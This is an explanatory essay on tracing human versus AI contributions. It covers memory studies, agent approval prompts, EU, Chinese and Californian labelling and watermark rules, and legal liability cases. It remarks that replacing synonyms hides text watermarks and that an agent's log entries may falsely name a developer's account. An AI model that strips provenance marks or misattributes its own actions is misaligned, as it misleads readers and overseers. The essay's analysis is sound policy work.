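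A label can also change a decision for reasons unrelated to the code. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese and colleagues, 2026), 125 students and professionals chose the better of two fixes for each of four security flaws. They were then told, falsely, that a person had written one fix and an AI the other, when AI models had written both. Most participants ignored the information, but some switched to the fix labeled human, and a few admitted that the label was the reason.

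Before that, participants had chosen largely on the merits as they saw them, preferring fixes that they understood, that seemed to remove the flaw and that kept the program working. They had up to 75 minutes for the whole task, or at most 19 minutes for each pair, and had to explain every choice. An approval given under those conditions is much better evidence of the reviewer's judgment than a click on a permission prompt.

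### What people remember and what they declare

Asking the people involved is an alternative to reading the record. Zindulka and colleagues, whose memory experiment appeared in the first section, estimated how often their participants correctly named the source of an idea and of the sentence about it one week later:

| Who supplied the idea | Who wrote the sentence | Idea's source correct | Sentence's source correct |
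|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |
| Person | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | Person | 37.7% | 79.0% |

The 37.7% is worse than guessing. People who had put an AI's idea into their own words usually remembered the idea as theirs. Their confidence in these answers averaged 80 out of 100 and was about the same whether they were right or wrong, so it wouldn't have helped identify the mistakes.

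The test was hard in some respects, because participants saw their sentences again but not the original ideas, and they couldn't look at their chat history. But a real declaration can come much later than a week after the work. Zindulka and colleagues mention that courts may ask lawyers which parts of a document an AI generated, sometimes months after filing. Xiao cites the experiment as one reason for building Reactant.

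People also leave out AI help that they remember. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler and colleagues, 2023), 30 people each wrote one postcard from New York themselves and produced three more with different amounts of AI help, posting them on a website immediately. They generally felt that the text of the AI-assisted postcards belonged more to the AI than to them. But when they filled in the author field, no more than seven of the 30 mentioned AI for any one postcard.

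The wording of the form seems to matter a lot. In a second study, 96 people received a finished postcard and chose its authors from a list that included "AI" and "GPT-3". This time 71 (74%) named the AI. The studies differed in other ways too, so the list may not explain the whole increase. When the researchers told the same participants that a human ghostwriter had written the text, 79 named someone other than themselves. Some participants thought AI needed no credit because it was a tool, like a word processor.

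A person may sign a piece of work to show that they stand behind it, while a reader may take the signature to mean that the signer wrote it. Declarations of authorship are more useful if people make them as they go, on a form that lists AI as an option and asks about ideas and wording separately. Even then, a person who honestly answers "no AI" can be wrong about where an idea came from.

### Taking on the work or taking the blame

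*More Effort or a Different Model?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026), a paper on AI code reviewers, describes in unusual detail what human approval can involve. An AI agent wrote the analysis scripts, computed every statistic, drew the figures and drafted the paper. The three authors reviewed the analysis, figures and text, and "take full responsibility" for the paper. They each checked 30 of the study's 90 code patches, but no person checked some of the other classifications.

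There is a good case for attributing an agent's work to the person who approved it. An editor who commissions an article, reads it closely and publishes it has made a real decision. People often put their names to words that someone else drafted. If approval didn't count, nobody would answer for anything an agent produced. One participant in the ghostwriter study took this view, reasoning that unlabeled AI text was acceptable if the person reviewed it before sending it.

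Approval can shift blame to a person without giving them any real control. A developer who resembles Anthropic's testers has about a one in 20 chance of catching a dangerous command when she answers her sixtieth approval prompt of the day. If the command destroys customer data, the log will record that she allowed it, but it won't mention the company that designed the prompt and decided what it displayed and how often it appeared.

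Each argument is right about a different kind of approval. Whether an approval makes a person fairly answerable depends on whether they saw the relevant facts, had the time and knowledge to judge them, and could have stopped the action. Researchers who spend days checking their paper meet those conditions much better than someone clicking through prompts. A person can accept responsibility without meeting them, as Shen and colleagues do for the classifications that nobody checked, but accepting responsibility isn't evidence that anyone checked.

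Even a careful approval doesn't change who produced the work. This matters for rules that give weight to a person's review, such as the EU's exemption from labeling for some AI-written text or a company's requirement that two people approve a change. A record that someone clicked "approve" can satisfy the wording of such a rule without serving its purpose, which is to have a person actually review the work.

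### Designs that make approval better evidence

The most obvious improvement is to ask for approval less often. One way to do this is with a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the agent can damage. When the sandbox approves routine actions automatically, Claude Code shows 84% fewer prompts, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). But Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session, so fewer prompts alone would not make people good reviewers.

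The prompts also have to show more. The same survey found that most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on one line, while the most informative displays, such as a before-and-after comparison of a file, accompany file edits and plans. For the DELETE command, a better prompt would show the number of rows, a few examples and whether a backup exists. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends showing whether the user can undo an action. If the log stored that display along with the answer, an investigator could at least establish what the developer could have learned from the prompt.

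Advance permission can have tighter limits. ConLeash, the system in *Options, Not Clicks*, lets a user set a boundary and asks again only when the agent tries to cross it. In some tests, people wrote rules in ordinary language, such as never sending a particular tax form to anyone. A rule like that is better evidence of what the user wanted than a long series of "Allow" clicks, because the user had to think of it and write it down.

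Showing provenance when people decide whether to accept a change has had mixed results. In a laboratory study by Tang and colleagues, which Jarmak considers the strongest evidence for disclosure, 28 participants checked and repaired code that a model had written. Those who knew its origin put more effort into some kinds of checking and did better, but their mental workload also rose. The code fragments were short. The larger experiment, with 385 developers, found that a label did not affect whether people accepted a revision. A label may help people more when they are already looking for faults than when they only have to say yes or no.

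*Who Owns the Text?* (Zhang, Bu and Dhillon, 2026) tested a prose editor that shows each AI suggestion in gray until the writer accepts it. The 176 participants felt less ownership of the AI-assisted texts than of the one they wrote alone, by 0.85 to 1.0 points on a seven-point scale. Matching the suggestions to the writer's own style raised ownership by about 0.43 points, but it also led people to accept more AI text. Every AI-assisted task used the gray text, so the study can't isolate the effect of the color. Once accepted, a suggestion turned black and looked the same as the writer's own words, although that is when a record of its source becomes useful.

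A history that stays attached to the work can correct some memory errors. In *Who Shaped What?* (Sahni, Dierk and colleagues, 2026), 20 people edited images with an AI, marked which contributions were theirs and then looked at a record of the suggestions and responses for each part of the picture. The record reminded them of exchanges they had forgotten, but it didn't always change whom they credited. Fourteen of the 20 rated their own contribution lower when the AI had suggested what to edit, even though they had chosen whether to accept each suggestion.

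## When AI-made content must be marked or labelled

In the EU, whether readers are told that an AI system wrote a text can depend on whether a person reviewed it. This rule is in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since August 2, 2026 and sets separate duties for providers and deployers. Providers, who offer AI systems under their own names, must mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that software can read. Deployers, who use those systems professionally, must visibly label deepfakes and some text about matters of public interest. A deepfake is an AI-made or AI-altered image, recording or video that resembles real people, places or events and would falsely appear genuine.

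Most of the detail comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), dated July 20. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means. Providers whose systems were on the market before August had until December 2 to start marking their output. That grace period has now ended, as Jarovsky noted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). The maximum fine for a violation is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies.

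Nobody has to mark older content. But if a model wrote an article on a public matter in July and a website published it in September, the labeling rule covers the article, because the date of publication determines whether the rule applies.

### Mixed work and standard editing

The marking duty can apply to content that is partly AI-made. The European Commission counts material that combines human and AI contributions as synthetic content, and the guidelines set no minimum AI share.

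Two exceptions to the marking requirement cover light editing. One is for AI systems that help with standard editing, meaning small changes that prepare existing content for publication, and the other is for systems that don't substantially alter what the user supplied, or its meaning. Both depend on whether the changes affect the content's meaning, style or intent. Grammar corrections, minor stylistic polishing, translations, transcripts and red-eye removal in photos are exempt. Summaries and rewrites that change a text's style, structure and meaning need a mark.

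The line is hard to draw because minor polishing is exempt but a change of "style" isn't, so two people could classify the same edited page differently. On Xexéo's proposed scales, the boundary lies somewhere along the Form scale, which runs from no changes to a new structure. The guidelines call for case-by-case assessment and don't suggest a measure, such as the share of words changed.

A chatbot that both drafts and proofreads has to mark its drafts but not its corrections. Separating the two across millions of responses would be difficult, but text watermarks make this largely unnecessary because they are barely detectable in proofread text.

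The marking duty doesn't cover source code or comments that are integral to it. The guidelines specifically exclude scripts, configuration files and SQL, a database language. They also exclude an agent's actions that people aren't meant to perceive directly, such as a web request or browser click. But if the agent writes a report for people to read, the provider must mark the report.

The European Commission excludes code from the duty to mark AI-made content, reasoning that the duty exists to protect people from deception and that code is meant for computers. This overlooks programmers, who read one another's code every day. Many of them report trusting code less when an AI wrote it. Still, including code would have achieved little, because watermarks in code are almost undetectable.

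### When a human review makes the label unnecessary

Deployers have to label AI-generated or AI-altered text if they publish it to inform the public on a matter of public interest. Examples include a listed company's report to investors and an AI summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision. The rule does not cover fantasy novels, ordinary product descriptions or internal memos. When an employee uses AI at work, the employer is the deployer.

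The EU provides free icons for the visible label, including "AI generated" and "AI modified". A publisher can also label only the part of a text that AI produced. These options are more informative than a single "AI" label, but "modified", like "mixed" in Agent Trace, doesn't specify how much was changed.

A publisher can leave the label off if someone has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and if a person or organization holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The guidelines define human review as a deliberate examination of the substance by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgment, which must at least include checking the facts. Editorial control means that someone, such as an editor-in-chief, has the authority to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds and uses that authority.

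A grammar check fails this test because it deals only with the wording. An editor could correct every comma in an article about a vaccine and still leave in a false figure for its side effects. A written policy isn't enough by itself, nor is an automated review or a quick approval by an editor who hasn't engaged with the substance. In one of the guidelines' examples, articles still need a label when one AI system writes them, another reviews and edits them, and a human editor makes a superficial grammar check.

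The review also has to come after the AI system's last substantive change. If an editor approves an 800-word article and the website's software then uses a model to cut it to 500 words for phone readers, the exception no longer applies and the shorter version needs a label. A second review would presumably restore the exception, although the guidelines don't cover this. A later spelling correction by the AI probably wouldn't void it, since the guidelines refer to "substantive" AI intervention.

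An authority may find it hard to establish whether a review took place. The EU's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues), published in June, gives companies a recognized way to demonstrate that they comply with Article 50. It asks publishers to identify who holds editorial responsibility and to describe the staff and procedures they use for reviews. Publishers don't have to document individual reviews, and media companies that already follow editorial standards can rely on their existing procedures.

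An authority could therefore check that the responsible person exists, that the company has a policy and that its staffing is plausible. If a website publishes 600 AI-written articles a day and has two reviewers who each work eight hours, they have 96 seconds per article, which is too little time to check the facts. If it publishes 20 a day, they have 48 minutes per article, which is enough for a careful review, but the authority couldn't tell from the staffing figures whether the reviewers had opened the articles.

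To investigate a single article, the authority would need other evidence, such as the document's edit history, messages between editors or mistakes that any fact-check would have caught. A publisher that kept no such records could still meet this part of the Code.

Requiring a detailed log of who questioned which paragraph could expose a newspaper's confidential sources, and Bontcheva and colleagues state that the commitment must not affect the protection of such information. Small publishers would also have to keep a log for every text. But a short entry with the reviewer's name, the time and a hash of the approved version would reveal much less. It would show whether the text changed after approval, though it wouldn't prove that the reviewer had read the article carefully.

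### What the Code requires of AI companies

For providers, the Code specifies which marks each kind of content needs:

| Content | Signed metadata | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form text under 200 tokens | No | No |
| Longer free-form text | No | Yes |
| Longer text in a PDF, Word or HTML file | Yes | Yes |
| Images, audio and video | Yes | Yes |

Free-form text, such as a reply in a chat window, has no file format around it to carry metadata, so the Code accepts a watermark alone. The 200-token threshold is about 150 words in English, and Bontcheva and colleagues expect it to fall as techniques improve. They acknowledge that a watermark may be less reliable in text just over the threshold than in a very long text.

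Watermark detection also depends on the language of the text. OpenAI tested its text watermark in all 24 official EU languages at a 1% false positive rate. At the standard watermark strength, its checker found the mark in 69.0% of the Spanish texts but only 42.2% of the Romanian ones. OpenAI could improve detection in the languages with lower rates by making the watermark stronger.

The Code also requires marks to withstand common changes, including swapping in synonyms, paraphrasing, and translating into another language and back, "to the extent technically feasible". That qualification matters a lot for text, because replacing a quarter of the words with synonyms hid the mark from OpenAI's checker in most test passages.

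Providers may also log their models' outputs, but a log alone doesn't satisfy the Code. Providers that keep a log must record only outputs and let users control what it stores and for how long. Someone who wanted to hide their use of AI could presumably keep their text out of the log. Detectors that work without a mark are also optional, because the Code's drafters didn't consider them mature enough.

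Every provider must offer a way to check for its marks, usually free and open to the public. For watermarks in free-form text, the provider may limit access to verified experts, because an unreliable result could mislead people. Bontcheva and colleagues list groups that must be able to get access, including regulators, the police, the media, fact-checkers, researchers, educational organizations and civil society groups. The restriction is supposed to end once more reliable checkers become standard.

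Companies that signed the Code also have until February 2, 2027 to make their watermark checkers work together. For example, they could build a shared checker or add a public signal to the content showing which company's checker to use. With either option, a fact-checker wouldn't have to run a separate test for every provider.

### Where company practice and the rules differ

Translations are exempt from the marking duty, but Anthropic confirms that Claude's translations carry a watermark anyway. A person could write an article in Polish, have Claude translate it into English and get a fully marked text that the law didn't require to be marked. Search Engine Journal also points out that Claude's mark can appear on text that its publisher has no obligation to label. A detected mark is therefore not evidence that a publisher broke the law.

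The translation exemption applies to the provider's duty to mark content, so publishers have reason not to rely too heavily on it. The European Commission lists an AI-supported translation reviewed by a person as an example of the human-review exception in the part of its guidelines on visible labels. That example would be unnecessary if translations never needed a label. An unreviewed translation of an article on a public matter therefore probably needs a visible label, even though the provider doesn't have to mark it.

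The watermark in Claude's code comments also goes beyond what the law requires, since the guidelines exempt code comments. Anthropic probably marks both translations and comments because its watermarking software doesn't check whether Article 50 requires a given text to be marked.

OpenAI leaves more to its customers. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT adds the text watermark in the EU, but companies that build products on OpenAI's models have to turn it on themselves. A company that sells a writing assistant under its own name in the EU is the provider of that assistant. It can rely on OpenAI's watermark but is still responsible for making sure the output carries a compliant mark.

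Access to OpenAI's text checker also appears narrower than the Code allows. OpenAI accepts applications from research, academic and similar institutions and considers other applications outside the program's current scope. The Code's list includes the media, fact-checkers and civil society groups, and Anthropic accepts applications from them.

### Edited text and removed marks in China and California

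China's rules cover text more broadly. Its *Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, in effect since September 1, 2025, require an explicit label that people can see or hear and an implicit one in the file's metadata. In text, the explicit label can go at the beginning, at the end or at a suitable point in between.

The *Measures* build on earlier Chinese rules for services that imitate a person when generating or editing text, where the result could mislead the public. Edited text can therefore need a label, and the *Measures* contain no express exemption for standard editing or for text that a person has reviewed. If a user asks for a copy without the visible label, the provider may supply one, provided its user agreement makes the user responsible for labeling. The provider must then keep a record for at least six months.

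People who post AI-made content online in China have to declare it, and platforms check its metadata. If a platform finds no metadata and no declaration but detects other traces of AI, it labels the content as suspected AI material. This could catch some unlabeled copies, but detectors can also mislabel people's own writing, especially if they used AI only for polishing.

China also forbids anyone to maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a label, or to provide tools for doing so. The EU has no equally general ban in Article 50. Under the Code, providers can't offer tools designed to get around the marks. They must also try to preserve metadata on files that users upload, and their terms of use must prohibit deliberately removing it. That prohibition covers only metadata, so it doesn't apply to someone who rewords a watermarked paragraph. Websites that only pass on other people's content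 aren't deployers, and the European Commission merely encourages them to keep the marks.

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day as Article 50. It applies to publicly accessible AI services with more than one million monthly users, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). These services must put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio they generate, give users the option of a visible one, and provide a free detection tool.

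California's AI Transparency Act doesn't require any disclosure for text. Its definition of a generative AI system mentions text, but LexBlog notes that legislators removed the word from the provisions that impose duties. The California Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* reports that the chairs of the working group that drafted the EU's marking rules called them "aligned" with California's. That may be a fair description for pictures and sound, but not for text.

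As enacted, California's law requires disclosures that are permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, where technically feasible. An amendment, described in BillSponsor's *California Assembly Bill 853*, requires large online platforms to check whether content carries provenance data in a widely adopted format from January 1, 2027, and bars them from knowingly removing that data where they can avoid doing so. From 2028, it also requires new cameras and other recording devices to offer a hidden disclosure. These dates and duties could still change, since TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* reports that lawmakers were already considering revisions when the Act took effect.

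### The release note and the commit

A model wrote 400 of the 600 tokens in the developer's release note. That is well over the Code's threshold, so if she used a chatbot in the EU, its provider should have watermarked those 400 tokens, even though she typed the rest herself. The provider also has to add metadata if the chatbot exports the note as a PDF, but not if she copies the text from a chat window.

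Her employer has to label the note only if it informs the public on a matter of public interest. Most release notes don't, because they are closer to product descriptions. But if the update fixed a fault that had exposed patients' medical records, the note could qualify. Even then, the company could leave off the label if someone who understood the fault checked the facts and the company took editorial responsibility. If the developer then asked the model to rewrite the approved note in a friendlier tone and published the result without another review, the new version would need a label.

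China's rules would normally require the service that generated the 400 tokens to add a visible label, whatever the note was about, but California's law wouldn't require one.

Article 50 requires no marks on the commit's 300 lines, because they are source code. The database command is exempt because it is SQL, and also because it is an agent's action that people aren't meant to perceive. The commit message is ordinary language, but few messages reach 200 tokens. It is less clear whether a long pull request description must be marked, since people read it and it isn't part of the code. Her colleagues can find out which 220 lines AI systems wrote outright only from the logs and trailers the team has chosen to keep.

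## Who is legally responsible for mixed work

Whether a text needs a mark or a label depends on whether an AI system produced it. Rules about responsibility mostly set in advance which person or company is responsible for a result, regardless of how it was produced. Copyright is the main exception, because US law protects only what a human contributed.

### Lawyers who sign invented citations

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing in US federal court certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that the legal arguments have a basis in existing law or in a serious case for changing it. State courts have similar rules.

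In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (September 2025), the California Court of Appeal fined a lawyer $10,000 for filing an opening brief in which 21 of the 23 quotations from earlier cases were fabricated. He had written the drafts himself, used ChatGPT to improve the writing and checked the result for errors with other AI tools, but he didn't read the final version before filing it. The court held that the responsible lawyer must personally read and verify every citation, whether it came from an AI tool or anywhere else.

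The lawyer who signs a filing may not be the one who used AI to prepare it. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), one lawyer did his research with ChatGPT, and a colleague signed the filing without checking the cases it cited, some of which were fake. A federal judge in New York imposed a single $5,000 fine on the two lawyers and their firm. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, and he criticized the lawyers more harshly for standing by the fake cases after the court questioned whether they existed.

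This rule is easy to defend because the lawyer controls whether the quotations are checked. Looking up 23 quotations takes a few hours at most, and nobody else has to cooperate.

### Companies bound by their chatbots and trading programs

A company is generally responsible for what its website tells customers, even if a chatbot wrote it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a man whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, didn't allow claims after travel.

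Air Canada suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and found that the airline had failed to take reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. It saw no difference between information on an ordinary web page and information from a chatbot. Air Canada had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts.

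Automated transactions can bind a company too. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, allows two programs to form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed what they did.

The best-known decided case is *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), from Singapore. A fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange left a program owned by the trading firm B2C2 without market prices. The program used a price its programmer had set in advance and sold ether for about 250 times the going rate. Quoine canceled the trades the next day. The Court of Appeal found that canceling them breached Quoine's contract with B2C2.

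Quoine had argued that the trades were void because of a mistake about the price. That defense depended on what the other side knew. Because a program knows nothing, the judges examined what the programmer had known from when he wrote the code until the trades. This approach works for a program that always does the same thing in the same situation, but it is harder to apply to an agent built on a language model, whose developers never chose a particular price.

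### AB 316 and the argument that the AI acted alone

A California statute now bars one version of Air Canada's argument. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which AB 316 added, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system can't argue in its defense that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The section took effect on January 1, 2026.

The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". The prohibition alone doesn't make anyone liable, since the plaintiff still has to prove a recognized legal wrong, such as negligence. The defendant can still present evidence about what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable and how much others were at fault.

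If a clinic's AI agent emails a patient's test results to a stranger, the statute bars the clinic from arguing that the agent acted on its own. The clinic can still argue that the patient gave the wrong address or that nobody could have foreseen the mistake. That last argument is close to the forbidden one, and courts will have to decide how to distinguish them.

A single accident could also bring an agent's maker, the company that customized it and the person who used it into the same lawsuit. None of them can blame the agent's autonomy, but each can blame the other two. The origin of the action then matters as evidence of who configured the agent, gave it instructions and approved its steps.

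### US copyright and the human share

Under copyright law, whether anyone owns a part of a work can depend on whether a human or an AI made it. AI researcher Stephen Thaler tried to register an image with his AI system listed as its only author. The US Copyright Office refused, and two courts ruled against him (Daily Journal, *Courts grapple with copyright limits as AI training lawsuits surge*). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on March 2, 2026.

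That case concerned an image for which Thaler claimed no human author, so it doesn't settle what happens to mixed work. The Copyright Office protects only the human part of a mixed work. According to *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright* (Mills, 2026), the office accepts that selecting and modifying material can count as authorship, but prompts alone don't.

*Zarya of the Dawn* is a comic book with images from the AI generator Midjourney. In 2023, the U.S. Copyright Office decided that copyright protected the text, which the author had written, and her selection and arrangement of the words and images, but not the individual images. She had retouched some of them, but the Office considered the changes to one character's lips too minor to qualify. She would have no copyright claim against someone who copied a single picture from the book, but she might have one against someone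 who copied whole pages.

Human material can also remain visible in an AI system's output. The same artist made another image, *Rose Enigma*, by giving an image generator her own ink drawing. The Office registered the parts of the drawing that viewers could still recognize in the image.

Applicants have to disclose AI-generated material that is more than trivial and exclude it from their claim. The Copyright Office denied registration for *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a prize-winning picture that Jason Allen made with Midjourney and then edited, because he wouldn't exclude the AI-generated part. According to Reed Smith's *How to navigate the distinction between AI generated material and AI assistive*, Allen told the Office that he had entered revisions and prompts at least 624 times, but he wouldn't reveal the prompts, which he considered confidential.

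Allen sued in September 2024 and argues that the law's human authorship requirement is less strict than the Office believes. In January 2026, the Office asked the court to uphold its refusal. The Fashion Law's *Copyright Office Doubles Down on AI Authorship Stance in the Midjourney Case* (2026) reports the Office's position that curating or refining AI output isn't enough unless the applicant limits the claim to their own contributions. Both sides have finished their written arguments, and McBrayer, a law firm, expected a ruling in the second or third quarter of 2026. The case could settle whether hundreds of prompts can amount to authorship, but the court could instead rule on the narrower ground that Allen refused to disclaim anything.

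### What counts as evidence of human authorship

A record made during the work has persuaded the U.S. Copyright Office to reverse a refusal at least once. The Office first refused to register *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, a picture assembled entirely from AI-generated pieces. The applicant then supplied a time-lapse video of himself choosing areas to regenerate and selecting among the results. In January 2025, the Office registered his selection, coordination and arrangement of the pieces.

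A reconstruction after the event was less successful in Italy. *Six prompts, 15 minutes, no copyright* (The Tokyo Ticker, 2026) describes a November 6 order by a court in Genoa. The supposed creators of some "Italian brainrot" characters, a cast of AI-generated internet creatures, wanted to stop the sale of trading cards and other products. Their main evidence was a reconstructed ChatGPT session of about 14 minutes, with six prompts and a seventh whose result they had discarded. The judge gave the reconstruction some circumstantial value but didn't accept it as a sign of authorship. An unsigned list of characters didn't help their case either.

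The order is interim and applies Italian law, which protects works made with AI tools if they result from the author's own intellectual work. The claimants' record was weak, but it also described little work, so even a perfect log of the same 14 minutes might not have been enough.

People who copy AI-assisted work have started to cite its origin as a defense or, in one case, to sue first. In California, Do Big wanted to use an "Italian brainrot" character in a game and has asked a court to rule that Mementum Lab, which claims the rights, has none. WNYC's *A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could shape who owns AI art* reports Do Big's argument that copyright requires a human author. If a company publicly praises its AI tools, a competitor may quote those statements against it in court.

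In the running example, US copyright could protect the 50 lines the developer typed, if they are creative enough. It could also protect her changes to the 30 edited lines, and perhaps the way she selected and combined the parts. The 160 lines from the agent and the 60 from the chat would probably have no protection of their own.

Her records would misstate that division. A commit trailer covers all 300 lines, so a competitor could cite it as evidence against human authorship of the 50 lines she typed. The checkpoint log counts the 60 pasted lines as human, so relying on it would lead her employer to claim too much.

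A copyright registration can be valid even if the application claims too much. Under *Unicolors v. H&M*, a 2022 Supreme Court decision, wrong information can void the registration only if the applicant knew it was wrong. Honest mistakes about the facts or the law are excused. That would protect someone who sincerely remembers an AI's idea as their own, as many participants did in the memory experiment by Zindulka and colleagues.

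### Logging duties for high-risk AI systems

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period.

These duties don't apply yet. The EU amended the AI Act with a regulation that took effect on July 27, 2026, as described in Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) gives the new dates for the high-risk rules:

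- **December 2, 2027** for stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software.
- **August 2, 2028** for AI systems in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

The logs required by the AI Act are meant to help people trace risks and monitor how a system operates, and they generally don't have to separate human contributions from the system's. For example, a recruitment system could record that it ranked an applicant 40th and that a recruiter rejected her an hour later, but not whether the recruiter read her application. But logs for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features must record who verified each result.

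A coding agent isn't high-risk under the AI Act merely because it can run database commands. Even after December 2027, the developer's employer could use her agent for ordinary maintenance without keeping the logs the Act requires for high-risk systems.

### The revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they weren't careless. It expressly includes software, and AI providers count as manufacturers. It covers products that companies put on the market or into service from December 9, 2026.

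A directive takes effect through national laws, and some countries started late on theirs. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in June that only about a third of member states had published draft bills. Covington (2025), another law firm, expects the new rules to lead to more claims.

Blaming the AI doesn't help a manufacturer in the EU either, because liability there doesn't depend on whether a person or an agent wrote the faulty code. A court asks whether the product was as safe as the public is entitled to expect. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior remains liable for harm caused by that behavior.

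Under the directive, source code by itself doesn't count as a product, and neither does information such as an e-book. The developer's 300 lines would therefore count only as part of running software, and her release note probably wouldn't count at all. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially, but a company that builds an exempt component into its own product can be liable for the component's defects.

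Only individuals can claim compensation, and only for death, injury, property damage or the loss of data that they don't use professionally. Someone who can restore deleted photos from a backup for free may have no financial loss to claim for.

Normally, the injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Because manufacturers hold most of the evidence, the directive changes this in several ways:

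1. If the claimant presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, the manufacturer has to disclose relevant evidence that it has. This can include new documents, such as a readable summary compiled from raw logs.
2. If the manufacturer fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective.
3. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. The European Union gives the example of a product that lacks a logging function required by law.
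4. If proving the case would still be excessively difficult, for instance because the claimant would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system, it is enough to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.

The manufacturer can try to rebut each presumption. It can also ask for evidence that the claimant holds, such as a chat history or a record of what the claimant approved.

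### What a missing log does to each side

If a log never existed and no law required one, its absence probably doesn't trigger the presumption against manufacturers that withhold evidence, which covers only evidence at their disposal. The logging duty for high-risk systems doesn't apply until December 2027, so it won't help most claimants before then.

Recording nothing is risky for a manufacturer. Without a log, the claimant has a stronger argument that proving the defect is excessively difficult. The manufacturer also loses evidence it may need, since it has to prove its own defenses, for example that the product was probably not defective when it went on sale.

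A company could also lawfully delete a log before it receives a claim about the logged event. The AI Act's minimum for keeping logs is six months, but an injured person has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. National law decides what happens if a company deletes evidence after it learns of a claim.

A US copyright registration certificate issued within five years of publication counts as initial evidence that the copyright is valid. A competitor who says that an AI wrote the code therefore has to produce evidence, which is difficult without access to the developer's logs. The Genoa claimants had no such certificate, so their weak records hurt their own case.

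A publisher that leaves an AI label off because someone reviewed the text is in a similar position to those claimants. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg warns that an informal or undocumented review is hard to rely on if anyone asks about it.

| Dispute | If there is no log | If the log is ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| A competitor copies registered code | The competitor struggles to show that an AI wrote it | Each side cites the entries that help it |
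| A consumer sues over defective software | Both sides lose evidence, and the court may lower the standard of proof | The consumer can argue that proof is too difficult |
| An authority questions an unlabeled article | The publisher struggles to show a real review | A bare "approved" entry is weak support |
| An employer blames a developer for a command | The employer has to rely on other evidence | The developer's account name counts against her |

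The last row is the most troubling because an agent may have produced an entry that reads `account=developer`, and a manager or judge may take it at face value. To correct the record, the developer would need the agent's session records, which may be on her employer's laptop or the AI provider's servers. Whoever controls those records could benefit if she takes the blame.

### Does the nearest human take too much of the blame?

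The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over what happened. A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the human operator protects the technology and the company behind it by taking the blame.

A fatal crash in Arizona in March 2018 illustrates the problem. One of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. The car's safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. Federal investigators concluded that Vasquez would probably have avoided the crash if she had been watching the road. But they also criticized Uber for supervising its drivers poorly, and found that the car's software made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside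 a crosswalk.

Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which reached a settlement with Herzberg's relatives. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. She wasn't blameless, but hers was the only criminal conviction, and she had the least say over the car's design, the test program and the long hours of watching a car that usually drove itself.

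The counterargument is that deciding in advance who is responsible is more practical. If responsibility depended on tracing every contribution, each party could blame another and the victim might wait years for an answer. A party that knows it will have to pay can buy insurance, restrict the agent or decide not to use it. Under the rule for lawyers, for example, every lawyer knows before filing who will be responsible for a false citation.

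The strength of that argument depends on whom the law holds responsible. Suppose a company's agents propose ten dangerous commands a year, and each would cost $20,000 if it ran. If developers catch 13.6% of them, as Anthropic's testers did, the expected loss is $172,800. If fear of punishment doubled the developers' catch rate, the company would save $27,200. If the company used a classifier that blocked 89% of the commands, the loss would fall to $22,000, a saving of $150,800. A developer clicking through prompts usually can't install that classifier, but her employer or the agent's maker can.

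A fixed responsible party therefore makes sense, but it should usually be a company that can change the system. Most of the rules above already make such a company pay compensation, since Air Canada, Quoine and the manufacturers under the directive all had more control than any individual user. This also helps victims, because a company is more likely than an employee to have the money.

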